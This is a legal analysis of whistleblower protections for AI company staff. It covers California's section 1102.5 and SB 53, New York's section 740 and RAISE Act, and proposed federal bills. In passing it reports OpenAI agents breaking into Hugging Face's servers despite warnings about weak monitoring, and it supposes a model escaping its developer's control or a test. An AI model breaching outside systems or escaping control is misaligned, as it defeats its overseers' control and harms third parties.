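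A company's promise not to sue protects an employee better than a promise not to dismiss her. If OpenAI tried to enforce the old ban on criticism against a former employee, she could show the judge the company's message releasing her from it. An employee who is dismissed despite a promise has to bring and pay for her own lawsuit and prove why the company dismissed her. A regulator might fine the company for misleading the public about its policy, but she would not normally receive any of the money.

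The White House accord is even weaker. Koch notes that President Trump called its commitments "morally binding", and an employee can't sue to enforce a moral commitment.

A company could make its promise more believable to staff by writing it into their employment contracts and agreeing not to change it without their consent. The contract could name the outside groups that employees may talk to, count exclusion from a share sale as retaliation, and let an independent arbitrator decide disputes, in which the company would have to justify any dismissal that followed a report. Korbak and colleagues asked for much less. They wanted OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

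## California and New York: workers who can sue their employer, and the new state AI laws

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code lets an employee of an AI company sue if her employer punishes her for reporting a breach of the law, so she does not have to rely on the company's promises. Devin Kim is suing xAI partly under that code. The section does not cover warnings about dangers that break no law. New York protects such warnings in every industry, and California protects those about certain AI catastrophes under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

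### What section 1102.5 protects

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. She may report it to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The law also protects her if she refuses to take part in the violation.

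The text, reproduced by FindLaw, protects whistleblowers in some situations where they would lose elsewhere. It covers reports made as part of an employee's job, so a company cannot deny a safety researcher protection by calling her warning routine work. It also protects employees whose employer only suspects them of reporting, and employees whose relative made the report.

The section covers only employees, although LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that frontier AI companies often use contractors to test their models. It also covers only violations and, according to the California Labor Commissioner's Office's *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, unsafe conditions in the employee's own workplace. The workplace provision would help a technician worried about the wiring in a data centre but not a researcher worried about what a model could do to the public.

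Finally, the section does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets. The federal immunity for confidential reports to officials protects her from a trade-secret lawsuit but does not clearly stop her employer from dismissing her. A careful employee would give the agency no more secret material than it needs to understand the violation.

### Lawson v. PPG

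Wallen Lawson looked after the paint maker PPG's products in Lowe's home improvement stores in Southern California. He says his supervisor told him in 2017 to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer had ordered. Lowe's would then have to sell the paint at a deep discount, and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline anonymously and told the supervisor he would not tint the paint.

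PPG investigated and ended the practice, but it left the same supervisor in charge of Lawson. Some months later, PPG fired him for poor performance. He had often missed his sales targets.

A federal judge rejected Lawson's claim using a three-step test from discrimination law. The employee first presents some evidence of retaliation, and the employer then gives a lawful reason for its action. Finally, the employee must prove that the reason is a pretext, which Lawson could not do.

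The California Supreme Court unanimously ruled that this was the wrong test. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), Justice Kruger wrote that courts must use the contributing-factor standard, which the legislature had added to the Labor Code in 2003 after Enron and other corporate scandals. Lawson therefore did not have to prove that PPG's reason was a pretext. PPG could still use his sales figures to argue that it would have dismissed him anyway, but would need clear and convincing evidence. His case went back to the trial court, according to the National Law Review's *California Supreme Court Ruling Affords Whistleblowers Greater Protection from Retaliation*.

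California's standard differs slightly from the one in *Murray v. UBS*. Kruger quoted a definition under which a contributing factor is anything that "tends to affect in any way" the decision. The Second Circuit later found that wording too loose in Murray's case. But she accepted that the employee has to prove retaliatory intent, a requirement that the US Supreme Court rejected for Sarbanes-Oxley two years later. Neither difference is likely to decide many cases, because evidence that a report led to a dismissal usually also suggests a motive.

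### What an employee can recover

In California, an employee can sue without first complaining to the state's Labor Commissioner. If she does choose to complain, she has a year to do it, according to *Labor Code 1102.5 California*, a law firm's guide. She can seek her job back, lost pay, other damages and a penalty of up to $10,000, which the employer pays to her.

Since 2021, courts have also been able to make an employer pay a winning employee's legal fees. According to the guide, this change made many good claims worth bringing. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) cites the objection that it would encourage employees to sue instead of settling. The change probably does encourage some suits, but without it few people could afford to bring a case like Murray's.

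LawAI calls the $10,000 penalty meagre. The engineer in the earlier example lost about $2.07 million, mostly in shares, so the penalty would cover about half a percent of her loss. Damages matter far more to her because the statute does not limit them to back pay. Her lawyer can claim the lost shares too, although the court would have to decide what they were worth.

### How arbitration keeps claims out of court

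Many employers require new staff to agree to take any future dispute to a private arbitrator. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes courts enforce most such agreements and overrides state laws that single them out. In 2019 California passed AB 51, which would have stopped employers from making arbitration a condition of employment, but a federal appeals court struck it down in *Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2023). If an employee has signed a valid arbitration clause, her employer can usually send her section 1102.5 claim to an arbitrator instead of a jury.

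Arbitration does have some advantages for the employee. It can be quicker than a trial; Murray waited about five years for his verdict. In *Armendariz* (2000), the California Supreme Court set minimum standards for arbitration agreements that employees have to sign. The arbitrator must be neutral and able to award whatever a court could, and the employer must pay the extra costs of arbitration.

But the arbitration hearing is private, and courts can overturn the result only on narrow grounds. Privacy matters more in a whistleblower case than in most employment disputes because a trial can put a company's internal emails on the public record, where regulators and other employees can read them. After an arbitration, the employee's former colleagues may not know that she brought a case.

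An arbitration clause between an employee and her employer does not bind the Labor Commissioner, who can still act on a complaint. California law also lets the employee ask a court for temporary relief if the arbitrator's award might otherwise come too late to help her, but neither option gives her a jury trial.

For claims under Sarbanes-Oxley, Congress voided arbitration clauses signed before the dispute. Suppose a company fires an engineer for reporting both a fraud on investors and a breach of a California AI law. She could take her Sarbanes-Oxley claim to a jury but might have to take her state claim to an arbitrator. California probably cannot ban such clauses itself, because federal arbitration law would override the ban.

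### New York's protection for warnings of danger

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects a worker who reports conduct by her employer that she reasonably believes violates the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Before an amendment took effect in January 2022, the danger had to come from an actual violation. Now she is protected even if the dangerous conduct is legal, and LawAI notes that a significant harm to one person can be enough to count as such a danger.

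The amendment also extended the section to former employees and individuals working as independent contractors. A freelance tester could therefore have a claim in New York but not in California. The worker has two years to sue and can ask for a jury, unless she has agreed to arbitrate. She can recover lost pay, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, if the employer acted maliciously, punitive damages.

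New York's law is less generous than California's in two ways. First, a worker normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before she goes to a public body. The law excuses her in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent and serious or she reasonably believes that the supervisor would destroy evidence. Second, an employer can defend itself by showing that it acted for some other reason, and New York's statute, unlike California's, does not require clear and convincing evidence of that. An employee with a mediocre work record who warned about a danger that broke no law would still have a case in New York, though a weak one, while she would have no case under California's section 1102.5.

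### SB 53: which employees may warn of a catastrophe

SB 53 was California's attempt to deal with dangers from AI that break no law. It applies to frontier developers, which *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In late January 2026, LawAI knew of only two companies that had publicly passed that threshold, OpenAI and xAI. Developers seldom publish the figure, so an employee may not know whether the law covers her company.

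A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In January only OpenAI qualified, but xAI probably does too now that it belongs to SpaceX.

The law protects a "covered employee" who warns of a catastrophic danger. Covered employees must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophe, a loss of control that injures someone, and the theft of a model's weights that causes injury or property damage. LawAI thinks the definition could include anyone who works on information security, since security staff help prevent such thefts. A court might instead limit it to the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. An employee in product design who sees a frightening test result is probably not covered under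 either reading.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that this danger comes from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

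- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes information that is already publicly available in a similar form, and the lawful activity of the federal government.

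The threshold leaves out many serious dangers. A model that could kill 40 people in one attack would not qualify. LawAI adds that a model might cause hundreds of deaths at different times and through different channels without any "single incident" that killed more than 50. The $1 billion alternative may also leave out some cases, because the employee still has to show a danger to public health or safety. A model that stole $2 billion from banks would meet the definition of a catastrophic risk, but the company could argue that the theft did not endanger public health or safety.

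California's statute requires an employee to have reasonable grounds, not proof, and the risk must be foreseeable and material but need not be more likely than not. A researcher who saw a 5 percent chance of a pandemic might therefore pass California's test but fail the British one, which requires the danger to be "likely". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The statute doesn't require such proof, but Rosenberg is right that its numerical thresholds will discourage people, because few employees can say with confidence whether a risk threatens 30 lives or 300.

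SB 53's clause on warnings covers dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, as the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told the Public Press. The newspaper's report that the law protects most warnings only after someone has been hurt seems to be a misreading. Most types of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that definition determines who counts as a covered employee and what the company must report to the state.

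### Violations that any employee can report

SB 53 may help AI employees most by giving them new violations to report. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

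Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of these duties, whether or not she works on safety. The product designer is protected if she reports that the company released a model without a test its own framework required, but not if she reports only that the model is dangerous.

In Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack example, the company misdescribes its test results. If it is a frontier developer, that false statement might now violate SB 53. But the law counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The company could argue that its model attacks only when a criminal directs it, so the statement was not about catastrophic risk. The employee would be safer if she could also show that the company had ignored its published framework.

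### Recipients, the anonymous channel and injunctions

A covered employee may report a lawful danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators, so SB 53 would not have protected the three OpenAI researchers for telling METR or Redwood about a risk. It also omits the Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives the companies' own incident reports. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

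The attorney general may pass a report on to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, and the public cannot obtain it through a records request. The law lets covered employees use the attorney general's existing hotline. The state must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during its first review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). LawAI's objection that the law does not guarantee confidentiality to people who report to the state therefore does not hold for hotline callers during that review. The greater weakness is that the attorney general has no clear power to act on a danger that breaks no law, so p, the chance that someone acts on the report, may remain low.

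Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except anyone accused of wrongdoing in the report. If OpenAI's executives received another warning about poor monitoring through this channel, they would have to share it with the board.

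An employee may use SB 53's anonymous reporting channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI points out that the law does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded fear could lose her anonymity and then her job, with no claim under SB 53.

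SB 53 also bars frontier developers from using a contract to stop covered employees from making protected reports. This ban covers only reports to the listed recipients, so a company may still forbid its staff to talk to newspapers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes it too broadly, as a ban on agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly.

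If a covered employee sues, the contributing-factor standard applies and the court may award her legal fees. She can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could put her back in her job while the case continues. The court grants one if it finds reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and it must consider whether her punishment would deter her colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. Employees suing under section 1102.5 can get similar relief.

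For someone paid largely in shares, an injunction could be worth more than back pay. The engineer in the earlier example expected $1.5 million of shares to vest over three years. If a judge restored her job for the two years it took to decide her case, $1 million of the shares would vest, and the two sides would not have to argue about their value. SB 53 also has no seven-day deadline like the one for British interim relief.

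### How the legislature narrowed SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, so the sponsors of SB 53 needed a bill he would sign. The table compares the law with the July 2025 version of the bill, which the committee described in an earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025).

| | July 2025 bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who may warn of a lawful danger | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
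| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Source of the harm | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one without meaningful human oversight |
| What the employee must believe | The company's activities pose a catastrophic risk | They pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk |

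Most of these changes narrowed the law, but halving the casualty threshold widened it. Under the July wording on cyberattacks, an employee at Bullock and Arnold's company could have reported a model that helped a criminal attack a power grid.

Legislators made most of the whistleblower changes between September 2 and 5, days before the final votes. Wiener's spokesman said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told CalMatters that the governor's office helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). It is still unclear who asked for which change, and Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the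 details.

Encode's Sunny Gandhi defended the result, saying that giving too many people these protections might lead to more unfair use, and that the sponsors took seriously the companies' fears about trade secrets and bad publicity. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had opposed any special rule for AI. They argued that existing law sets a clear standard, illegal conduct, whereas researchers working on new technology may disagree about what is dangerous. They also claimed that Sarbanes-Oxley already protects reports of dangers to public health, but that law protects reports of fraud and securities violations.

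The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, backed an early draft but called the narrower coverage "concerning". In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credits the law with giving employees a secure channel and requiring companies to tell them their rights.

Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to limit where a report may go, as SB 53 does, but a much weaker reason to limit who may report. A contractor who sends test results to the attorney general exposes no more than an employee who sends the same file. The business groups' worry about vague alarms is more serious, but the "specific and substantial" standard already addresses it. Excluding contractors mainly deters reports from some of the people companies hire to look for dangers.

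### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to advise him. The group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The experts observed that most whistleblower laws focus on violations, but a company can create a clear risk without breaking any law, for example by releasing a model without following its own safety policy. They suggested that lawmakers "may consider" protecting a broader range of reports, perhaps by borrowing the idea of good-faith reporting from cybersecurity.

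SB 53 covers the experts' example by making it illegal for a large frontier developer to ignore its own framework. An employee of any rank can now report a developer that does so. For dangers outside the framework, the legislature chose a stricter standard than good faith and added the casualty threshold.

The law differs most from the report on who gets protection. According to the Public Press, the experts thought that covering contractors and other third parties as well as employees would bring "stronger accountability benefits". The July bill took this approach, but the September amendments removed contractors.

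There is no public data yet on how much employees use the new protections. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of covered employees' reports each year. By the same date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier developer. The Assembly committee warned that, as training becomes more efficient, a model capable of catastrophic harm may take less computing power to train than the law's threshold. Federal law can override SB 53, and some bills in Congress would do so.

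### The RAISE Act, Illinois and an appeal to AI workers

New York's counterpart to SB 53 is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it on December 19, 2025, according to ML Strategies, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules under it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley.

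An early version of the bill protected employees and contractors who reported problems and set fines of $10,000 per violation. The Public Press reports that New York will instead rely on section 740. Whistleblowers probably lost little from the change, since section 740 already protects contractors and covers warnings about dangers that break no law. If a developer's model could help someone poison 20 people, a safety researcher in the developer's San Francisco office would get no protection from SB 53 for reporting the danger, but her colleague in Manhattan could rely on section 740.

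The RAISE Act will still help whistleblowers by giving them new violations to report. Large developers will have to disclose their safety measures and quickly report safety incidents. Until January, a developer that conceals an incident does not break those rules, so an employee would have to show that it posed a danger or broke some other law.

AI employees in Illinois have basic protection under the state's general whistleblower statute, even without SB 315, the state's frontier AI measure. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the statute covers employees in every industry who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger. This standard is easier to meet than SB 53's requirement of reasonable cause, and it sets no minimum number of casualties.

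On September 17, 2026, FingerLakes1.com, a local news site, reported that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, had called on AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026)). They can report anonymously through her office's online portal. Her alert did not name a company or an investigation. James will enforce the RAISE Act once it takes effect, and her office can already pursue fraud, poor data security and hacking.

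The alert tells employees that the government wants to hear from them, and the portal makes it harder for an employer to identify who reported. Neither changed who has legal protection. A New York worker who uses the portal without first trying to tell a supervisor may lose her claim under section 740 unless an exception applies. If a safety researcher in San Francisco warns New York about a danger that breaks no law, SB 53 may not protect her, because "the Attorney General" in that law presumably means California's.

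## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and its rivals in Congress

A federal statute could give safety researchers in San Francisco and Manhattan the same protection. The most direct attempt is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on May 15 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House the same day.

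The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would ban retaliation against whistleblowers. It would not offer cash rewards or a right to sue over the wrongdoing itself, so an insider who reports a danger and suffers no retaliation would receive no money.

### What an employee could report

The bill would protect reports of:

- an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire emerging AI technology by theft or other means
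- a violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or committed in the course of it
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

The bill uses the term "AI violation" for both the lawbreaking and the failure to respond.

The security clause is broad enough that an engineer who finds her company's newest model on a poorly protected server would not have to show that anyone had broken a law or tried to steal it. But the technology must be at least comparable to the state of the art, so a lapse involving a three-year-old model might not count. The clause also does not cover a model that escapes. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, nobody acquired OpenAI's technology, so an employee who had foreseen the breach would have had to rely on the clause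 on danger for protection.

The employee must reasonably believe that she is reporting one of these problems. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin describes the test as good faith, but the bill's text is stricter, because an honest fear without good grounds would not qualify.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business. It does not limit protection to safety staff and has no casualty threshold like the one in California's SB 53, so a nurse could use it to report a dangerous diagnostic system at her hospital.

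### From the Labor Department to court

An employee could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or a member or committee of Congress. She could also tell her supervisor, or a colleague she reasonably believes can deal with the problem.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act might not protect an employee who reports only to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center evaluates AI models, but its guidelines are voluntary, so an employer might argue that it is not a "regulatory" agency. The employee could avoid that argument by sending the same letter to a member of Congress.

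An employee punished by her employer would complain to the Labor Department under the same procedure and contributing-factor standard as in Sarbanes-Oxley. As under that law, if she had no final decision after 180 days, she could move the case to federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with her old seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal fees.

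The bill would let an employee sue up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after she learned the important facts, but never more than ten years after the retaliation. Gitau and colleagues read this as whichever deadline is later. The bill does not contain those words, but the ten-year limit would be pointless if six years were the maximum.

However, these limits apply only to the lawsuit, and she has to complain to the Labor Department first. For that complaint, the bill adopts the rules of the aviation whistleblower law, which gives workers 90 days. An engineer who believed she had six years and waited four months could lose her claim. The bill seems to combine Dodd-Frank's long deadlines, which suit a law that lets people go straight to court, with a procedure that starts at an agency. Sarbanes-Oxley avoids the problem by setting its own 180-day limit for the complaint, and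 this bill could do the same.

No contract could waive employees' rights under the bill or force them into arbitration before they seek relief. The arbitration rule would help workers in California, because the state probably cannot ban such clauses itself.

### "Failure to appropriately respond"

Federal employees are protected if they report a substantial and specific danger. Under the AI bill, the danger counts only if someone has also failed to respond to it appropriately. Gitau and colleagues say no other federal whistleblower law contains this wording. They object that an employee would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that nobody knows what an "appropriate" response is. An employer could point to any measure it took, however superficial, and argue that the employee's report was not protected.

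Bullock and Arnold somewhat overstate the burden, because the employee would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. In their example, a company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around. An engineer who had got around them herself would have good grounds to believe the response was inadequate, whatever the company said about its efforts.

The phrase causes more trouble when an employee is the first to notice a danger. Suppose an engineer discovers that a model will help users make a nerve agent. She tells her manager, and he fires her the next day. The company could argue that she had reported a danger but no failure, because it had not yet had a chance to respond. If he had ignored her for a month and she had complained again, the second complaint would have qualified for protection. The bill may therefore give the least protection to the first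 internal warning, which is often the best chance to fix the problem quietly.

The table applies the bill to some reports by an employee of a frontier developer.

| What she reports | Would the bill protect her? |
|---|---|
| The company left its newest model on a poorly secured server | Yes, even if no law requires better security |
| The company's hiring software breaks federal discrimination law | Yes |
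| The company skipped a safety test that SB 53 obliged it to run | Not on that ground alone |
| Managers have brushed aside evidence that a model could help someone poison 20 people | Probably |
| She has just found that evidence, and managers have not yet seen it | Doubtful |
| Any of these, but only to a newspaper or an outside evaluator | No |

The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach would have had a fair case. The executives' reply, that the tests had to move fast, looks like a failure to respond. OpenAI could still have argued that weak monitoring is a general worry rather than a "specific" danger.

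Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase, leaving the wording that federal employees have relied on for decades. That would solve the problem of the first warning and give judges existing cases to follow.

### Outside evaluators and unpaid testers

Outside evaluators may learn that a developer published only the favourable results, or set up a test so that it would understate what the model could do. But the bill covers employees and contractors, and it defines an employer as someone who pays them for work. It may not protect a researcher at a nonprofit such as METR, which may test a model under a partnership without being paid by the developer.

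Gitau and colleagues conclude that such a researcher has no protection against the developer. But the bill forbids employers to retaliate "directly or indirectly", so if a developer pressed METR to dismiss her, she could argue that it had retaliated indirectly. Her claim would be much weaker if the developer simply cut off her access to the model, which is the easier and more likely form of retaliation.

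One proposal would cover anyone given access by a developer, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. These people could go directly to court if the Labor Department was the wrong place for their complaint. The proposal cites as one precedent a 2013 law that protects employees of federal contractors when they report wrongdoing, although the government does not employ them.

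This amendment would cover the outside assessors now working inside OpenAI, but not an academic who finds a flaw in a public chatbot. Sayidali and colleagues point out that independent researchers can lose their accounts or be sued for breaking a product's terms of service. Protecting these researchers is harder because a company must still be able to block real attackers.

Money would not help an unpaid tester much either, because double back pay would give her nothing. She would need a court to restore her access.

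### Violations of state AI law

The clause on lawbreaking covers only federal law, but California and New York have written the main American safety rules for frontier developers. Gitau and colleagues propose adding violations of state AI laws and letting employees report them to state officials.

An employee in California who reports a breach of SB 53 already has a claim under section 1102.5. The federal amendment would still help her by doubling her back pay and letting her take the case to a jury even if she had signed an arbitration agreement.

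They would also protect people who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal, or who help a colleague make a report. Federal employees already have both protections.

### Equity and visas

The bill provides double back pay and other damages but does not mention company shares. Gitau and colleagues cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a court held that stock options are not wages, and want the bill to state that back pay includes equity and similar compensation.

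The change would matter a great deal to the engineer in the earlier example, whose dismissal cost her about $2.07 million: $75,000 in salary, $1.5 million in unvested shares and about $497,000 from the delay in selling her vested shares. The unvested shares would all have vested within three years. If her case took that long and the court counted them as back pay, doubling the salary and those shares would give her $3.15 million, about one and a half times her loss, instead of the $150,000 she would get for salary alone. If she had only a one in five chance of winning, the remedy would be worth about $630,000 to her when she decided whether to report, or about 30 percent of her loss, although an employer might call the full award a windfall.

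Gitau and colleagues propose that withdrawing an employee's work visa sponsorship because of a protected report should count as retaliation. A worker who produced documents showing what she had reported and how her employer reacted could receive permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending.

The protection has to start when a whistleblower on a visa files her complaint, because she might have to leave the country long before she could win. Starting it this early could tempt someone about to lose a visa to file a weak complaint, so the proposal would require documentary evidence at the outset. The idea comes from the POWER Act, which is also only a proposal, so Congress would be trying something fairly new.

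### Agreements that deter people before they speak

Under the bill, an employer could not enforce an NDA against someone who had made a protected disclosure. That would do little for an employee who stays silent because she believes the NDA forbids her to report. Gitau and colleagues would follow the SEC's Rule 21F-17 and forbid agreements that employees could reasonably read as a ban on reporting.

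An employee who has never spoken up has suffered no retaliation and is unlikely to sue to enforce this ban, and the bill gives no agency the power to fine her employer. The ban would therefore work best alongside another of their proposals, to let the Labor Secretary fine a company up to 1 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. A developer with revenue of $5 billion could owe $50 million for each violation.

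They also suggest criminal penalties for individual managers who retaliate knowingly and wilfully, with up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the victim had disclosed a substantial danger. Many AI safety warnings would meet that condition, so the five-year maximum could easily apply in most cases.

Another proposal would protect workers after they report by adding a California rule to federal law. California presumes that an employer retaliated if it punishes a worker within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer shows otherwise. Under a federal version of this rule, the OpenAI executive who lost her job within weeks of objecting to a launch would not have had to prove that the objection was the reason, if it was a protected disclosure.

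### Going public

An employee who went to the press would have no protection under the bill, even if she had told every official on its list and nobody had acted. Gitau and colleagues would protect a public disclosure in any of these cases:

- She had reported through the proper channels and nobody took adequate action within a reasonable time.
- She reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious.
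- She reasonably believed that a report would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

They would exclude classified information. In their own guide for legislators, two of the four authors, Ganz and Koch, advise against protecting public disclosure, so even supporters of strong protection have not settled the question. The argument for protecting it here is that Congress could regulate AI companies more lightly if insiders were free to warn the public when something went wrong.

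The third condition seems too loose. No federal agency has clear authority over most dangers from AI, so an employee could often reasonably believe that an official report would be futile. The exception could become the normal route unless Congress also gave some agency the power to act.

### The case for a narrower law

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups urged the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill to back it. They argued that insiders had often disclosed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

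California business groups objected to SB 53 that researchers may disagree about what is dangerous. That objection is stronger against the federal bill, which would expose almost any employer that uses AI to such disputes, rather than only a few developers, as SB 53 does. A delivery firm, for example, could face a claim for double back pay from a driver who thought its route-planning software was unsafe.

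The phrase about an appropriate response adds little for an honest employer. An employer could also defend it on the grounds that, without it, an employee might claim protection for raising a danger the company had already dealt with, but a danger that good safeguards have removed is no longer "substantial".

Some workers may already have similar protection. The federal contractor law that Gitau and colleagues cite covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and several AI developers hold federal contracts. But a court might require the danger to have some connection with the contract, and employees of developers without federal contracts could not use the law.

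A better argument for a narrow law is that Congress could set safety duties for developers and protect people who report breaches of them. Employees and companies would then both know which reports were protected. But the law would not protect people who reported dangers Congress had not foreseen, unless it also required developers to report any serious danger they found.

### The defence bill amendment

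In July 2026 the Senate bill was still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). A month earlier, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, had tried a faster route by proposing what Sayidali and colleagues call "nearly identical" protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year.

Sayidali and colleagues write that the amendment strengthens the proposal by covering contractors as well as employees. The 2025 bill already covers independent contractors, so the amendment may not differ on this point.

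Proposing an amendment does not guarantee a vote. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 23 lists amendments to the defence bill that the Senate ordered "to lie on the table", where they remain unless a senator calls them up. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the bill, but its announcement did not mention AI whistleblowers. The House released its own version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two still differed.

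### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of a much broader law, the Great American AI Act. Section 113 of the draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) copies the enforcement rules of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act almost word for word, including double back pay and the ban on waivers. It also offers no reward.

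The draft changes what an employee may report. It defines an "AI violation" as a breach of federal law and drops the clauses on security lapses and failures to respond to danger. But it protects "any other lawful disclosure" under the statute for federal employees. That statute covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, violations of any law, and refusals to obey illegal orders.

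If a court applied that list to private workers, the draft would protect more than the original bill in several respects. An engineer could report a danger without waiting to see how the company responded, and could probably report a breach of SB 53 too. But the borrowed statute deals with federal employees, so a company would argue that its staff cannot make a disclosure "under" it. The company could also cite the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, which describes section 113 as protecting reports of "a violation of federal AI law". Congress could settle the matter by copying the wording on danger into the draft instead of referring to another statute.

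The draft would at least create more violations to report. Large developers would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day. If Congress adopted the SEC's award percentages, an insider whose report led to a $50 million fine would receive between $5 million and $15 million.

In return, the draft would stop states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. General employment laws such as section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would survive. SB 53's ban on retaliation might not, because it applies specifically to companies that develop frontier models. Trahan's office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would turn leading state protections into national standards. For reports of dangers that break no law, it would do so only if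 courts interpreted section 113 broadly.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, days after news of the Hugging Face breach, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the draft's provisions on frontier developers as the FRONTIER Act. They left out the whistleblower section, and none of the new bill's nine sections, as described in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), protects employees from retaliation. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, calls the omission odd because the bill would set up a confidential channel for the public to report incidents.

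State law would protect some employees who used this channel, so the commentary goes too far when it adds that an employee could not keep her job afterwards. Suppose a developer hid the fact that a model had escaped from a test, which the bill would require it to report. An employee in San Francisco who told the government would be reporting a breach of federal law, so section 1102.5 would protect her. An employee in a state with a weaker statute, or a contractor in California, might have no claim.

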